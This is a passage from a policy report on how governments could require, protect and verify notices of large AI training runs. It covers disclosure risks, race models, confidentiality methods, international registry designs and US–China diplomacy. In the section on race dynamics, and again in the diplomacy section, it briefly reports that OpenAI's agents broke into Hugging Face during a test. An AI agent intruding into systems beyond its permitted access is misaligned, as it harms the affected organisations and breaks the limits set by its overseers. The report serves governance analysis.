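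The authority can also prepare for the research methods at little cost. Nobody can repeat part of a run if the developer has deleted the checkpoints. A 16-bit copy of the 2-trillion-parameter model takes about 4 terabytes, so 90 daily copies would take about 360 terabytes, plus some data for restarting the training. The developer could keep the copies itself and give the authority only a hash of each one on the day it is made. Shavit has suggested that companies start publishing such hashes voluntarily. Once the authority has the hashes, the developer can no longer rewrite its records to fit a false declaration, even if inspectors need several more years to learn how to check those records.

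## What a declaration reveals and how to limit it

The details that help an authority prepare for a new model could also help a competitor beat the developer to market or help a hostile state steal the model. The harm a declaration does depends on who reads it, which fields they see and how soon they see them.

### What a rival could work out

Suppose a rival obtains the first notice filed by Example AI, the invented developer of the 100,000-chip run. The notice, filed on 1 February, gives 1 March as the likely start, 120 days as the expected length and 30 days for government testing afterwards. The rival can expect a release from about the end of July, nearly six months ahead. It could rush out its own model in mid-July, or sign long contracts with large customers before Example AI's release. Belfield expects companies to worry about this, and notes that competition policy sometimes treats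 release dates and cost structures as commercially sensitive.

The compute figure reveals the run's approximate cost. At the price Erben and colleagues use, $7 million per 10²⁵ FLOP, a run of 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $260 million.

The rival learns more from the calculation behind the figure. The 2 trillion parameters and 26 trillion tokens show that Example AI trains its model on 13 tokens per parameter. The rival also learns that reinforcement learning takes about a sixth of the total compute. A dense model needs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it generates, or 4 × 10¹² FLOP here, so the rival can estimate what the model will cost to run and roughly how far Example AI could cut its prices.

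The capability forecast becomes more sensitive when a rival can compare it with the declared compute. If the rival needed 7.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to score 70 per cent on the same benchmarks, it would learn that Example AI expects to match that score with half the compute. The rival could then infer that a better method probably exists, though not what it is.

The description of the data shows how Example AI divides its training between web text, code and books. A competitor could copy the mixture, and publishers could use the line about books as a lead for a copyright claim. Avoiding a lawsuit is a poor reason to keep the description secret, but a company that has paid for exclusive data has a fair reason to keep the details confidential.

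A hostile state would care most about the site. From the address and dates, its spies could learn where the model's parameters will be and that they will be worth stealing from about the end of May, when pre-training should finish. Example AI also puts its security at RAND level 3, two levels below the highest, so hackers would know that it doesn't claim to be able to stop the most capable attackers. Belfield proposes giving the level to the government and telling the public only whether a company considers its security sufficient to meet its commitments.

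Belfield doubts that companies can keep the location of the largest clusters secret for long. A cluster that draws a gigawatt makes economic sense only for frontier training, and satellite images can show gas turbines beside it or its connection to a power plant. But the invented cluster draws only about a tenth of a gigawatt and could plausibly be serving customers. Satellite images also would not show when a run starts. The combination of site and date is therefore worth protecting even if everyone knows the site exists.

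The names of the evaluators are probably the least sensitive field. Companies usually publish them after training, and there are so few AI safety institutes and outside testers that naming them would hardly help an attacker.

### What a notice shows about intentions

A foreign government would also want to know why Example AI is training the model, but it could not tell from the notice. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, which makes it difficult for states to limit one without the other. The same pre-trained model could help schoolteachers or, after fine-tuning a year later, help an army plan operations, and the notice for the original run would be the same in both cases.

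Some fields might even increase suspicion. Example AI forecasts its model's score on a hacking test so that officials can prepare for a dangerous model, but a rival government could read the forecast as evidence of a programme to build cyber weapons.

A notice also cannot prove that the developer would stop if something went wrong. Example AI promises to pause if the hacking score reaches 60 per cent, but it gives up nothing by making that promise. OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to hold back its largest reinforcement-learning run is better evidence of willingness to stop, because the company delayed its plans.

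The absence of a notice is informative only if someone would probably notice an undeclared run. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival is secretly training a very large model. If it would detect such a run 90 per cent of the time and has seen nothing, the chance falls to about 2 per cent:

0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.02

If it would detect the run only 10 per cent of the time, the chance is still about 18 per cent, so the rival's silence should barely reassure it.

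### When openness endangers the party inspected

Disclosure can be dangerous enough to prevent an agreement altogether. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model two states in dispute. One may secretly build weapons, and the other may respond by attacking or building its own. They could both save the cost by agreeing not to arm, but the potential cheat has to fear detection. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains and losses, the condition is:

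[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the total the two sides save by keeping the agreement, so it is also the most that one can offer the other for complying. G is how much better off the cheating side would be with the new weapons than after getting caught, and k is the cost of trying. In the model, a successful effort always becomes known.

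With invented values of 0.1 for λ, 10 for S, 50 for G and 1 for k, the right side is 4 and the left side is 1 + 9τ. So τ, the chance that monitoring detects the effort in each period, must be at least one in three.

Coe and Vaynman add that monitoring must also not reveal so much about the inspected state's defences that the other state would rather attack, or build more weapons, than keep the agreement. If inspectors could reach the one-in-three chance only by learning that much, no agreement would be possible. Without this trade-off, the two states could always agree, however tempting it was to cheat.

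They test the theory on three periods whose arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They could not agree on aircraft or armies, because factories could quickly switch from civilian to military production and only inspectors could tell the difference. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. A company short of chips might object to a detailed declaration for a similar reason.

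Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

The United States and the Soviet Union handled the problem better in the treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided that these would expose too many of their own secrets. They instead chose limited inspections and a sensor at a missile factory. The sensor showed whether a missile leaving the factory was the banned type but revealed no technical details of the permitted ones.

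A data centre can switch from serving customers to training a model without looking any different from outside. In this respect, training runs resemble interwar aircraft more than battleships, so an agreement between rivals would need cooperation. A short notice reveals much less than an inspection but gives the other side little assurance. The conflict between secrecy and assurance becomes serious when inspectors want to check the notice, because the same building may hold the model's parameters, customers' messages and military work.

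The theory applies less to domestic rules, since a government can require its own companies to report. It also assumes that each state knows how much openness could harm the other. The United States did not know this about Iraq, so a state that refuses some disclosures under an AI treaty should explain which secrets it is protecting.

Vaynman later argued that leadership changes or unrest can make agreements possible. Rivals that relied on informal understandings may then accept a lightly monitored agreement, which could include a simple exchange of notices. Rivals that expect deception are more likely to want intensive verification.

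### Whether information makes a race more dangerous

Even a truthful notice that exposes no military secret could make its readers less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score always wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster equally bad for every team.

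The teams also differ in their enmity, which is how much they mind losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't care who succeeds. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If it were further ahead, it would be more careful.

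The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge only in the third row, where the teams are less hostile and cutting safety gives a large advantage compared with skill.

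Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. For two states, the first one's chance of winning is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here k₁ and k₂ are the two scores, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718) and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If the first state leads by 0.2, it wins about 55 per cent of the time when m is 1, 77 per cent when m is 6 and 98 per cent when m is 20.

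Public information can give states less reason to race if they discover they are far apart, but if they discover they are close, they may cut safety sharply to get ahead. In a simulation with high enmity, public information was safer than private information when m was below about 6 and more dangerous above it. The race also became more dangerous in every scenario when the loser's mistakes could cause a disaster as well as the winner's. That possibility seems realistic for AI, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of a model that the company never intended to release.

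A training notice would change much less than these two models assume. Competitors can already test each other's released AI systems, and a notice describes only the computation and expected results of the next one. If the notice goes confidentially to the developer's own government, competitors learn nothing from it, so neither model gives a reason to object. The concern applies when a government publishes or leaks the notice, or exchanges it with a rival state.

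It is also unclear how decisive the AI race is. Scaling laws make the benefit of more compute fairly predictable, which suggests that the race is highly decisive, but a company that falls behind with one model may lead with the next. If rivals are close and think the next model could settle the race, publishing dates and compute months ahead could be harmful. Publishing them after release would be much safer, because a competitor could no longer cut its own testing to release first.

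Neither model includes a regulator, and both let competitors choose any level of safety. A competitor that learns a rival is close can therefore cut safety without limit. If a law required thorough testing before release, and officials used the notices to enforce it, competitors would have less room to cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that their model doesn't let states decide what to disclose. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

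### The danger of guessing

If a training run is kept secret, rivals may overestimate it. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting about missile production. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. The United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race if it had credibly shared its true capabilities.

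AI companies could make the same mistake. A competitor that heard a rumour that Example AI was about to start a run of 10²⁷ FLOP might shorten its own tests to keep up. A reliable notice that the run would use 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP and was due to end in June would remove some of that pressure. News that the run had been delayed or cancelled would probably help even more.

But Khrushchev's boasts also show why a notice has to be reliable. A developer might exaggerate a planned run to discourage competitors or impress investors, so an authority should check for overstated declarations as well as understated ones.

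Other Cold War cases suggest that disclosure can provoke a race and secrecy can avoid one. When the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the United States hurried to catch up and launched its own four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. These examples support telling a rival when it has overestimated a run, but not necessarily when it has underestimated one. But a government can't publish only the reassuring notices, because everyone would soon learn that a missing notice meant a larger run than expected.

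### Developers' objections and what they already publish

When BIS consulted on its quarterly reporting rule in 2024, CCIA asked for "necessary safeguards", and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that BIS had not justified such frequent reports. Frequent reports reveal more if they leak, because a competitor could compare them and see how a company's plans are changing.

The public comments may understate what individual companies feared. Under the Federal Register notice, companies could file a confidential version of their comments alongside the public one. Any company worried about a particular secret would have had good reason to put the details in the confidential version.

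Developers already disclose some of the same information voluntarily, though mostly after training. They describe outside testing in system cards (the reports that accompany new models), and some have given their RAND security level in their safety frameworks. Meta disclosed technical details of Llama 3, and OpenAI disclosed its chip count for GPT-6 Astra, only after training those models.

These disclosures show that much of the information loses its value to competitors once the model is released, but not that companies would be equally willing to share it beforehand. Companies also tend to publish what makes them look good, so an authority that relied on voluntary disclosure would probably hear less about weak security or disappointing runs.

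### Confidentiality in law

According to the Federal Register, BIS would have treated everything companies submitted as confidential under its own regulations and section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act. That section forbids officials to disclose such information unless the president decides that withholding it would be against the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully breaks the rule can go to prison.

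The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to protect trade secrets when it publishes its list of models with systemic risk. But Article 52(6), reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, doesn't specify when the Commission must add a model. Adding one during training would reveal a product the company had not announced, so the Commission should normally wait until release.

Legal confidentiality barely limits officials, because they still see the whole declaration. But it prevents outside researchers from checking whether officials use the information well, and it may prevent the authority from sharing it with another country that needs a warning. Legal confidentiality also doesn't stop foreign spies. An authority that stores every frontier developer's plans in one place is an attractive target, which is a good reason not to collect details it doesn't need.

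### Ways to reveal less

#### Ranges and delays

An authority could publish a range instead of the exact figure. For Example AI, a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP would put the cost between $70 million and $700 million. The limits of each range should match the legal thresholds, so that readers can tell which duties apply. Officials still need the exact figure to compare with the chip-hours, because a developer that used 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP could truthfully report the same range.

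If the authority delays publication until after release, competitors lose the chance to respond early. The delay does not affect officials, but it also leaves schools, employers and independent researchers without warning. The authority should set a final date for publication even if the developer never releases the model, because otherwise a company could keep its largest internal runs secret from the public forever.

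#### Different readers

The authority could also give each reader only the fields they need. Evaluators need the dates and the tools the model will use, but not the data centre's address. A cybersecurity agency needs the address, but not the training data mixture. For the most sensitive details, officials could read the documents on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors sometimes do.

Limiting what each official sees makes contradictions harder to spot. An official who sees the compute but not the number of chips can't tell whether the run is physically possible in the time declared. A small group should therefore have access to everything it needs to check the figures.

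#### Sealed commitments

A developer can prove later what it forecast without revealing the forecast now. It writes the forecast in a file and calculates the file's hash, which is a short code computed from the contents. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into a 64-character code, and changing one digit in the file produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the code or to make another file with the same code.

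The developer sends the authority only the code and hands over the file after the run. Anyone can then recalculate the code from the file and confirm that the developer hasn't changed the forecast.

The developer must also add a long random number to the file before calculating the code. Without it, a competitor could guess the file's contents and check each guess against the code. If the file contained only the amount of compute, between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP and given to two significant figures, there would be about 180 possibilities, and a computer could try them all in a fraction of a second.

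Sealing a field prevents officials from using it for early warning, so it would be a poor choice for the dates or the expected hacking ability. Sealing suits details that matter mainly for checking the declaration afterwards, such as the exact mixture of data. The code also doesn't prove that the developer was honest when writing the file.

A developer could cheat by sealing several forecasts and opening only the one that turned out best. The authority should accept only one numbered commitment for each run and treat a refusal to open it as a breach. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar presumption for treaties, under which a party's refusal to cooperate counts against it.

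#### A trusted intermediary

Rival states could give their declarations to a third party that reports only whether each run complies with the agreement. Coe and Vaynman write that this would, in principle, remove the conflict between transparency and security. But each side may suspect that the third party will hide the other side's violations, or that spies will infiltrate it.

The states could instead rely partly on small clusters of computers that both sides can physically secure, as Baker and colleagues propose. Agreed programs on these computers would check data, code and models without either side seeing the other's secrets. Much of this technology is still untested. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification can concentrate information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

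Using an intermediary gives the verifying state the least information of all the options. If the intermediary tells it only that a run is within the limit, the state can't use that answer to prepare for the new model, and it has no figures of its own to check whether the answer is right.

#### Dividing up the sample declaration

Example AI's first notice could combine several of these methods:

| Reader | What they would see | When |
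|---|---|---|
| Public | The developer's name, a compute range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP and the half-year in which training should end | On filing |
| Evaluators | Dates, tools, and expected scores on risk tests | On filing |
| Cybersecurity agency | Address, dates and security measures | On filing |
| A few technical officials | All of the above, the exact compute, the chips and the full calculation | On filing |
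| Technical officials | The exact mixture of data, sealed at filing | When training ends |
| Public | The compute figure and the forecasts | A year after release, or two years after training if the model remains internal |

The technical officials would still learn from the start whether the data included biological sequences, because they may need to call in specialists. A competitor that read only the public version in February would know that a large training run should end by 30 June 2027, but not the exact end date or how soon a release might follow.

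## Building an international registry

A national registry records the large training runs on one government's territory. Through an international registry, governments would also learn about runs elsewhere, and it could help them combine their records of a run that spans several countries. No such registry exists for AI, but researchers have been designing them since 2023, and states already maintain similar ones for satellites and chemicals.

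### From national registries to treaty drafts

In July 2023, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for national registries of large generative models in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute. Developers would confidentially tell their government each model's size, training methods, data and known capabilities.

That October, leading Chinese and Western scientists took up the idea at the International Dialogues on AI Safety and called for mandatory registration of models above a certain level of capability. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, they extended the proposed requirement to training runs. They also wanted a country's access to global markets to depend on an international audit of its rules, which would give other governments a reason to care whether its registry worked.

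Later proposals gave international bodies more to do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed an agency that would monitor and certify national systems. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) proposed a "conditional AI safety treaty", under which training above a compute threshold could continue only while auditors found the risks acceptable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) published the full text of MIRI's draft treaty, under which states would report runs directly to a treaty body.

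Treaty drafters have focused more on chips than on training runs. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of where AI chips are, but only four require an authority's approval before training. Chips are easier to list because they last for years, while a run lasts for months.

### Four designs

| Design | Who files | Who sees the entry | What follows | After a false or missing entry |
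|---|---|---|---|---|
| National registries that exchange summaries | The developer files with its government, which sends a summary abroad | The home government sees everything, other governments only the summary | Other governments may ask questions | The home government can impose a penalty, and others can only complain |
| An agency that certifies national systems | The developer files with its government | The home government, while the agency checks how well the national system works | The national regulator assesses the run and may later have to approve it | The regulator halts the run, and a state without a certified system cannot import advanced chips |
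| Conditional AI safety treaty | The developer, through its national AI safety institute | The institutes that oversee the audits | Audits of the model, its security and the company's governance | Audits may expose a false entry, and the institutes can pause development |
| Direct reporting to a treaty body | The state, for its own runs and those of companies under its jurisdiction | The treaty body, which shares information with the United States and China | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing | The state must report and halt the run, which may resume only with approval |

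#### Exchanging summaries

An exchange of summaries could start soonest, because each government would keep its own law and its companies' secrets. For the 100,000-chip run, Example AI's government might send other governments only what it makes public when the company files its notice. A foreign government could use the summary to prepare for a new model but could not check the figures. If it suspected an unregistered run, it could only ask the other government about it.

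#### Certifying national systems

Belfield's agency would check that the national regulator required notices of training runs and acted on them, without needing to read Example AI's notice itself. Under this plan, a regulator should halt any frontier run that its developer failed to report, and might also punish the developer and the data centre.

The threat to cut off chips is credible because so few companies make them. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item on the list of controlled nuclear goods. But the threat would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and it is becoming less effective against China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that Chinese companies are ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while China builds its own, though he thinks China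 is probably many years behind (reported in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Certification is also better at detecting weak regulators than dishonest ones, because a government that helped its own developer hide a run could still have excellent written rules.

#### Pausing when audits fail

The conditional treaty would allow training runs above the threshold, subject to audits. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Most institutes would need much stronger powers to do this, since they usually test models by agreement with the company. They would also have to agree on what counts as unacceptable, possibly while a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars was paused.

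#### Reporting to a treaty body

The draft by Scher and colleagues is by far the strictest. It would simply ban Example AI's run, which is 370 times larger than the draft allows. A developer planning a permitted run of, say, 5 × 10²³ FLOP would go through these steps under Article IV:

1. Its government reports the run to the treaty body before it starts, with an estimate of the compute, all the training code and supervised access to all the data.
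2. Inspectors at the site check that the code uses only methods on an approved list.
3. The American and Chinese inspectors each give written approval. Either can refuse or demand changes.
4. During training, the treaty body can ask for copies of the model and can order a pause if it sees worrying behaviour.

The inspectors may not take away any data or storage devices. The treaty body would agree in advance on small changes the developer could make, and the developer would report each one.

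A missing entry is serious under this draft because the parties must assume that a developer who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build a superintelligence. The draft sets up a procedure for settling disputes so that states rarely need to take "Protective Actions", which could include disrupting a violator's AI development.

A French company would therefore need Chinese and American consent for a fairly modest run. Either country could use its veto to slow a competitor, and the inspectors would see methods that a rival would want. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to bring others in through influence, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions. They admit that inspections could leak secrets, that the United States would give up its lead in AI under the treaty, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. Intrusion on this scale makes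 sense only to enforce a ban, since a government that mainly wants early warning can get it from a summary.

### How well existing registers work

| Register | What states file | How many file | A known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN register of space objects | Launch date and place, orbit and general function, after launch | States have registered almost nine in ten satellites and other spacecraft, by the UN's estimate | Vague descriptions of military satellites |
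| Chemical Weapons Convention | Stockpiles, factories, and past and planned work with listed chemicals | Nearly all of the 193 members have filed a first declaration, many of them late | Syria's incomplete declaration |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yearly reports on laboratories, outbreaks and vaccine factories | About half of the members in recent years, and fewer before | The Soviet Union filed reports while hiding a huge weapons programme |

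States need only file with the space register "as soon as practicable". The register still works fairly well, partly because anyone with a good telescope or radar can usually spot an unregistered satellite. Training runs can't be observed this way, so an AI registry with equally loose rules would probably do much worse.

The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to what an AI registry would need, because members also declare their plans. They report next year's work with certain chemicals at least 60 days before the year begins. If a factory adds work later, its government must declare it at least five days before it starts. An AI registry could likewise require a yearly forecast, plus a notice shortly before any training run added later.

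The United States, one of the Chemical Weapons Convention's strongest supporters, submitted its declarations on the chemical industry in 2000, about three years late, because Congress had been slow to pass the necessary law. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, but inspectors kept finding gaps in its account for more than a decade. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but none appears ever to have done so.

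The two weapons conventions have nearly the same members, so membership is unlikely to explain the difference in their filing rates. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation of several hundred people who follow up on missing declarations and inspect factories. The Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit of a few people and no inspectors, and its members have made only a political commitment to submit reports. Nobody translates these reports, so many officials cannot read what other countries have sent.

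Two states can exchange far more information than 190 states can. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, the two sides sent each other more than 25,000 notifications in twelve years, or about six a day. But Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the exchange stopped. An AI registry would handle far fewer notifications, since the forecasts for models above 10²⁶ FLOP imply about two new models a month worldwide.

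### Practical steps

Before governments can exchange notices, they need to require companies to file them. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argues that the two countries would first have to make their companies report serious incidents and then agree on when to tell each other. The same applies to training runs. The EU requires notices, but American federal law and China's filing rules do not, so neither the US nor China would have a complete list to share.

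#### A common unit and form

Governments already count FLOP in slightly different ways. The draft by Scher and colleagues converts the total to 16-bit operations and uses the higher of that figure and the actual number of operations. The European Commission counts every operation equally. The two rules should give the same answer for 16-bit and 8-bit training, but a 32-bit run would presumably count double under the draft.

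Disagreements about which stages of training to count matter more. States could argue about this for years, or they could list the compute for pre-training, post-training and synthetic data separately and let each government add up the figures by its own rules.

The form should consist mostly of numbers, dates and codes, which need no translation. A state with no large runs should file a one-line statement saying so. Otherwise nobody could tell whether it had nothing to report or had failed to report.

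#### A national contact point

Each government needs one office that receives entries from developers, sends summaries abroad and answers questions about them. Triolo expects an incident channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. An office handling training notices could open only on working days, but one handling incidents would also need staff on duty at night, so a government would save money by giving both jobs to the same office.

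#### Secure transmission

The United States and Russia send missile notices through dedicated centres with their own communication links, and the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has a secure electronic system for declarations. An AI registry could use a similar system, with regular test messages so that senders and recipients know it works. The registry should hold only summaries, to make it a less tempting target for spies.

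#### A procedure for questions

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that receives a question about its compliance has ten days to answer. With the same deadline, governments could complete two rounds of questions about Example AI's run in the four weeks between its notice and the start of training.

If the answers are unsatisfactory, technical staff from both sides could meet. The registry should then mark the entry as disputed and publish how many questions each state has left unanswered. That would put some pressure on a government without revealing anything about the run.

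### Runs that cross borders

When several countries take part in a space launch, they have to agree which of them will register the object. Each may think another should do it, particularly when one country's rocket carries another country's commercial satellite.

An AI registry could avoid this by setting rules in advance for who files what. The developer's home state would file the main entry and receive a run number. Every country that hosted some of the chips would file a short entry with the same number. If Example AI did its pre-training with 60,000 chips in one country and 40,000 in another, the two host entries would show about 1.9 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Without the shared number, both hosts might report the full 3.1 × 10²⁶, and the registry would appear to contain two large runs.

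A run can also move after it has started. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice and approval before anyone moves AI chips. But a run can move without its chips, and a 25-gigabit-per-second connection could carry Example AI's 4 terabytes of parameters in about 21 minutes. The old host therefore needs to update its registry entry, and the new host needs to file one, before training resumes.

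Rented chips are the most sensitive case. According to TechRadar, some Chinese organisations have rented computing power abroad that they could not buy at home, and the US Commerce Department has recently restricted this. If a Chinese company trained a model in a Malaysian data centre, an honest entry would show American officials where to enforce their export rules, so the company would have good reason not to file. States could promise not to use entries for trade enforcement, but Washington would find it hard to make that promise or to convince Beijing of it.

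Taiwan is another difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips but does not belong to the UN and cannot join most treaties. It nevertheless accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

### Military and government runs

Governments will be tempted to leave their own runs out of an international registry. The EU's AI Act already excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If the registry made the same exception, any state could exempt a run by moving it to its defence ministry. Scher and colleagues would close this gap by requiring each state to report its own runs as well as those of its companies.

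However, no defence ministry would willingly send a rival its training code. States list military satellites in the space register but say very little about their purpose, and an AI registry could adopt a similar compromise. A military entry could give the training run's size range, its approximate dates and an official to contact, and leave out the purpose, the data and the test results.

When they thought it worthwhile, states have given enemies information that seems more sensitive than the approximate size of a training run. Under a classified agreement that accompanied the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons.

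A military entry can also help the state that files it. Suppose inspectors at a shared data centre calculate that its chips performed 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the only entry is Example AI's run of 3.7 × 10²⁶. The remaining 2 × 10²⁶ would look like a secret run. If the state had registered a military run of about that size, the entries would match the inspectors' total, and nobody would need to know what the model did.

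Still, the registry would miss a lot of military AI. An army can take a civilian model and adapt it with a few per cent of the original compute, far below any likely threshold. It could also train a large model at a secret site, which only intelligence agencies would have much chance of finding. The registry would probably reduce surprises about very large models, but it cannot show how many weapons use AI or who controls them.

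### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China held their first official AI exchange of 2026 during trade talks in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchange candid and constructive. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the two sides, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent*, 2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls the talks the "Super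 Intelligence Dialogue" and said the governments would meet by November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

None of the public announcements mentions notice of training runs. Bessent came closest on 10 November, when he said in a speech that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (quoted by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin (2026) that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Either topic could raise the question of when governments first hear of a new model.

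The incident channel is still mostly a plan. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The experts who spoke to VOA suggested different triggers. Triolo suggested an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If Chan is right, officials might never use the channel for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face.

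Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks included this (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither side has explained how anyone would monitor it. The agreement concerns how armies use AI and would not require them to declare what they train.

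United Daily News reported that the next AI dialogue would be on 27 November, but neither government appears to have published any results from it. Military talks have been more regular. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington in early November and another on avoiding unsafe encounters at sea later that month. Disagreement among American officials was slowing a planned memorandum on preventing accidents. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

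A channel for reporting incidents can grow into something closer to a registry, though this may take a long time. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other about nuclear accidents, and to give advance notice of missile launches only if the missile would leave the launching country's territory in the other's direction. They extended notice to all launches of long-range ballistic missiles in 1988.

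### Which states should start

#### The United States and China

Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so an agreement between the two would cover most of the relevant training runs. They already have a dialogue, and two governments can agree on a reporting form faster than twenty can. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone halted AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, while a halt by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. This estimate shows how much of the frontier the two countries control, although it concerns a halt rather than reporting.

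The relationship is fragile, though. Trade officials lead the AI talks, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A dispute over chips or rare earths could easily end both the talks and the truce. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship can support.

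#### Allies

Belfield would build the agency from cooperation between allies, starting with the network of AI safety institutes. Allies already share secrets and have fewer reasons to suspect each other's motives. They could test the form on real runs and fix any confusing fields before a rival was involved. Together they also control most of the chip supply chain.

A registry without China would miss many of the runs its members most want to know about. China might see the registry as another export control, especially if members used it to decide who could buy chips. The EU would have to supply most of the entries at first, because it has a notification rule in force and the United States does not.

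#### Every state

If only some states join, a developer can move its training run to one that has not. A registry open to all would leave fewer such places, and smaller countries might accept rules more readily if they had helped to write them. China says it wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*), but Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The biological weapons reports also show that states can fail to file when nearly 190 have promised to and nobody has the staff to remind them.

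Allies should probably test the form first, while the United States and China try a much smaller exchange through their incident channel. For example, each could tell the other every quarter how many runs above 10²⁶ FLOP had finished on its territory. The count would usually be a single digit and would reveal no company's plans. But it would be reliable only if both governments first required their developers to report.
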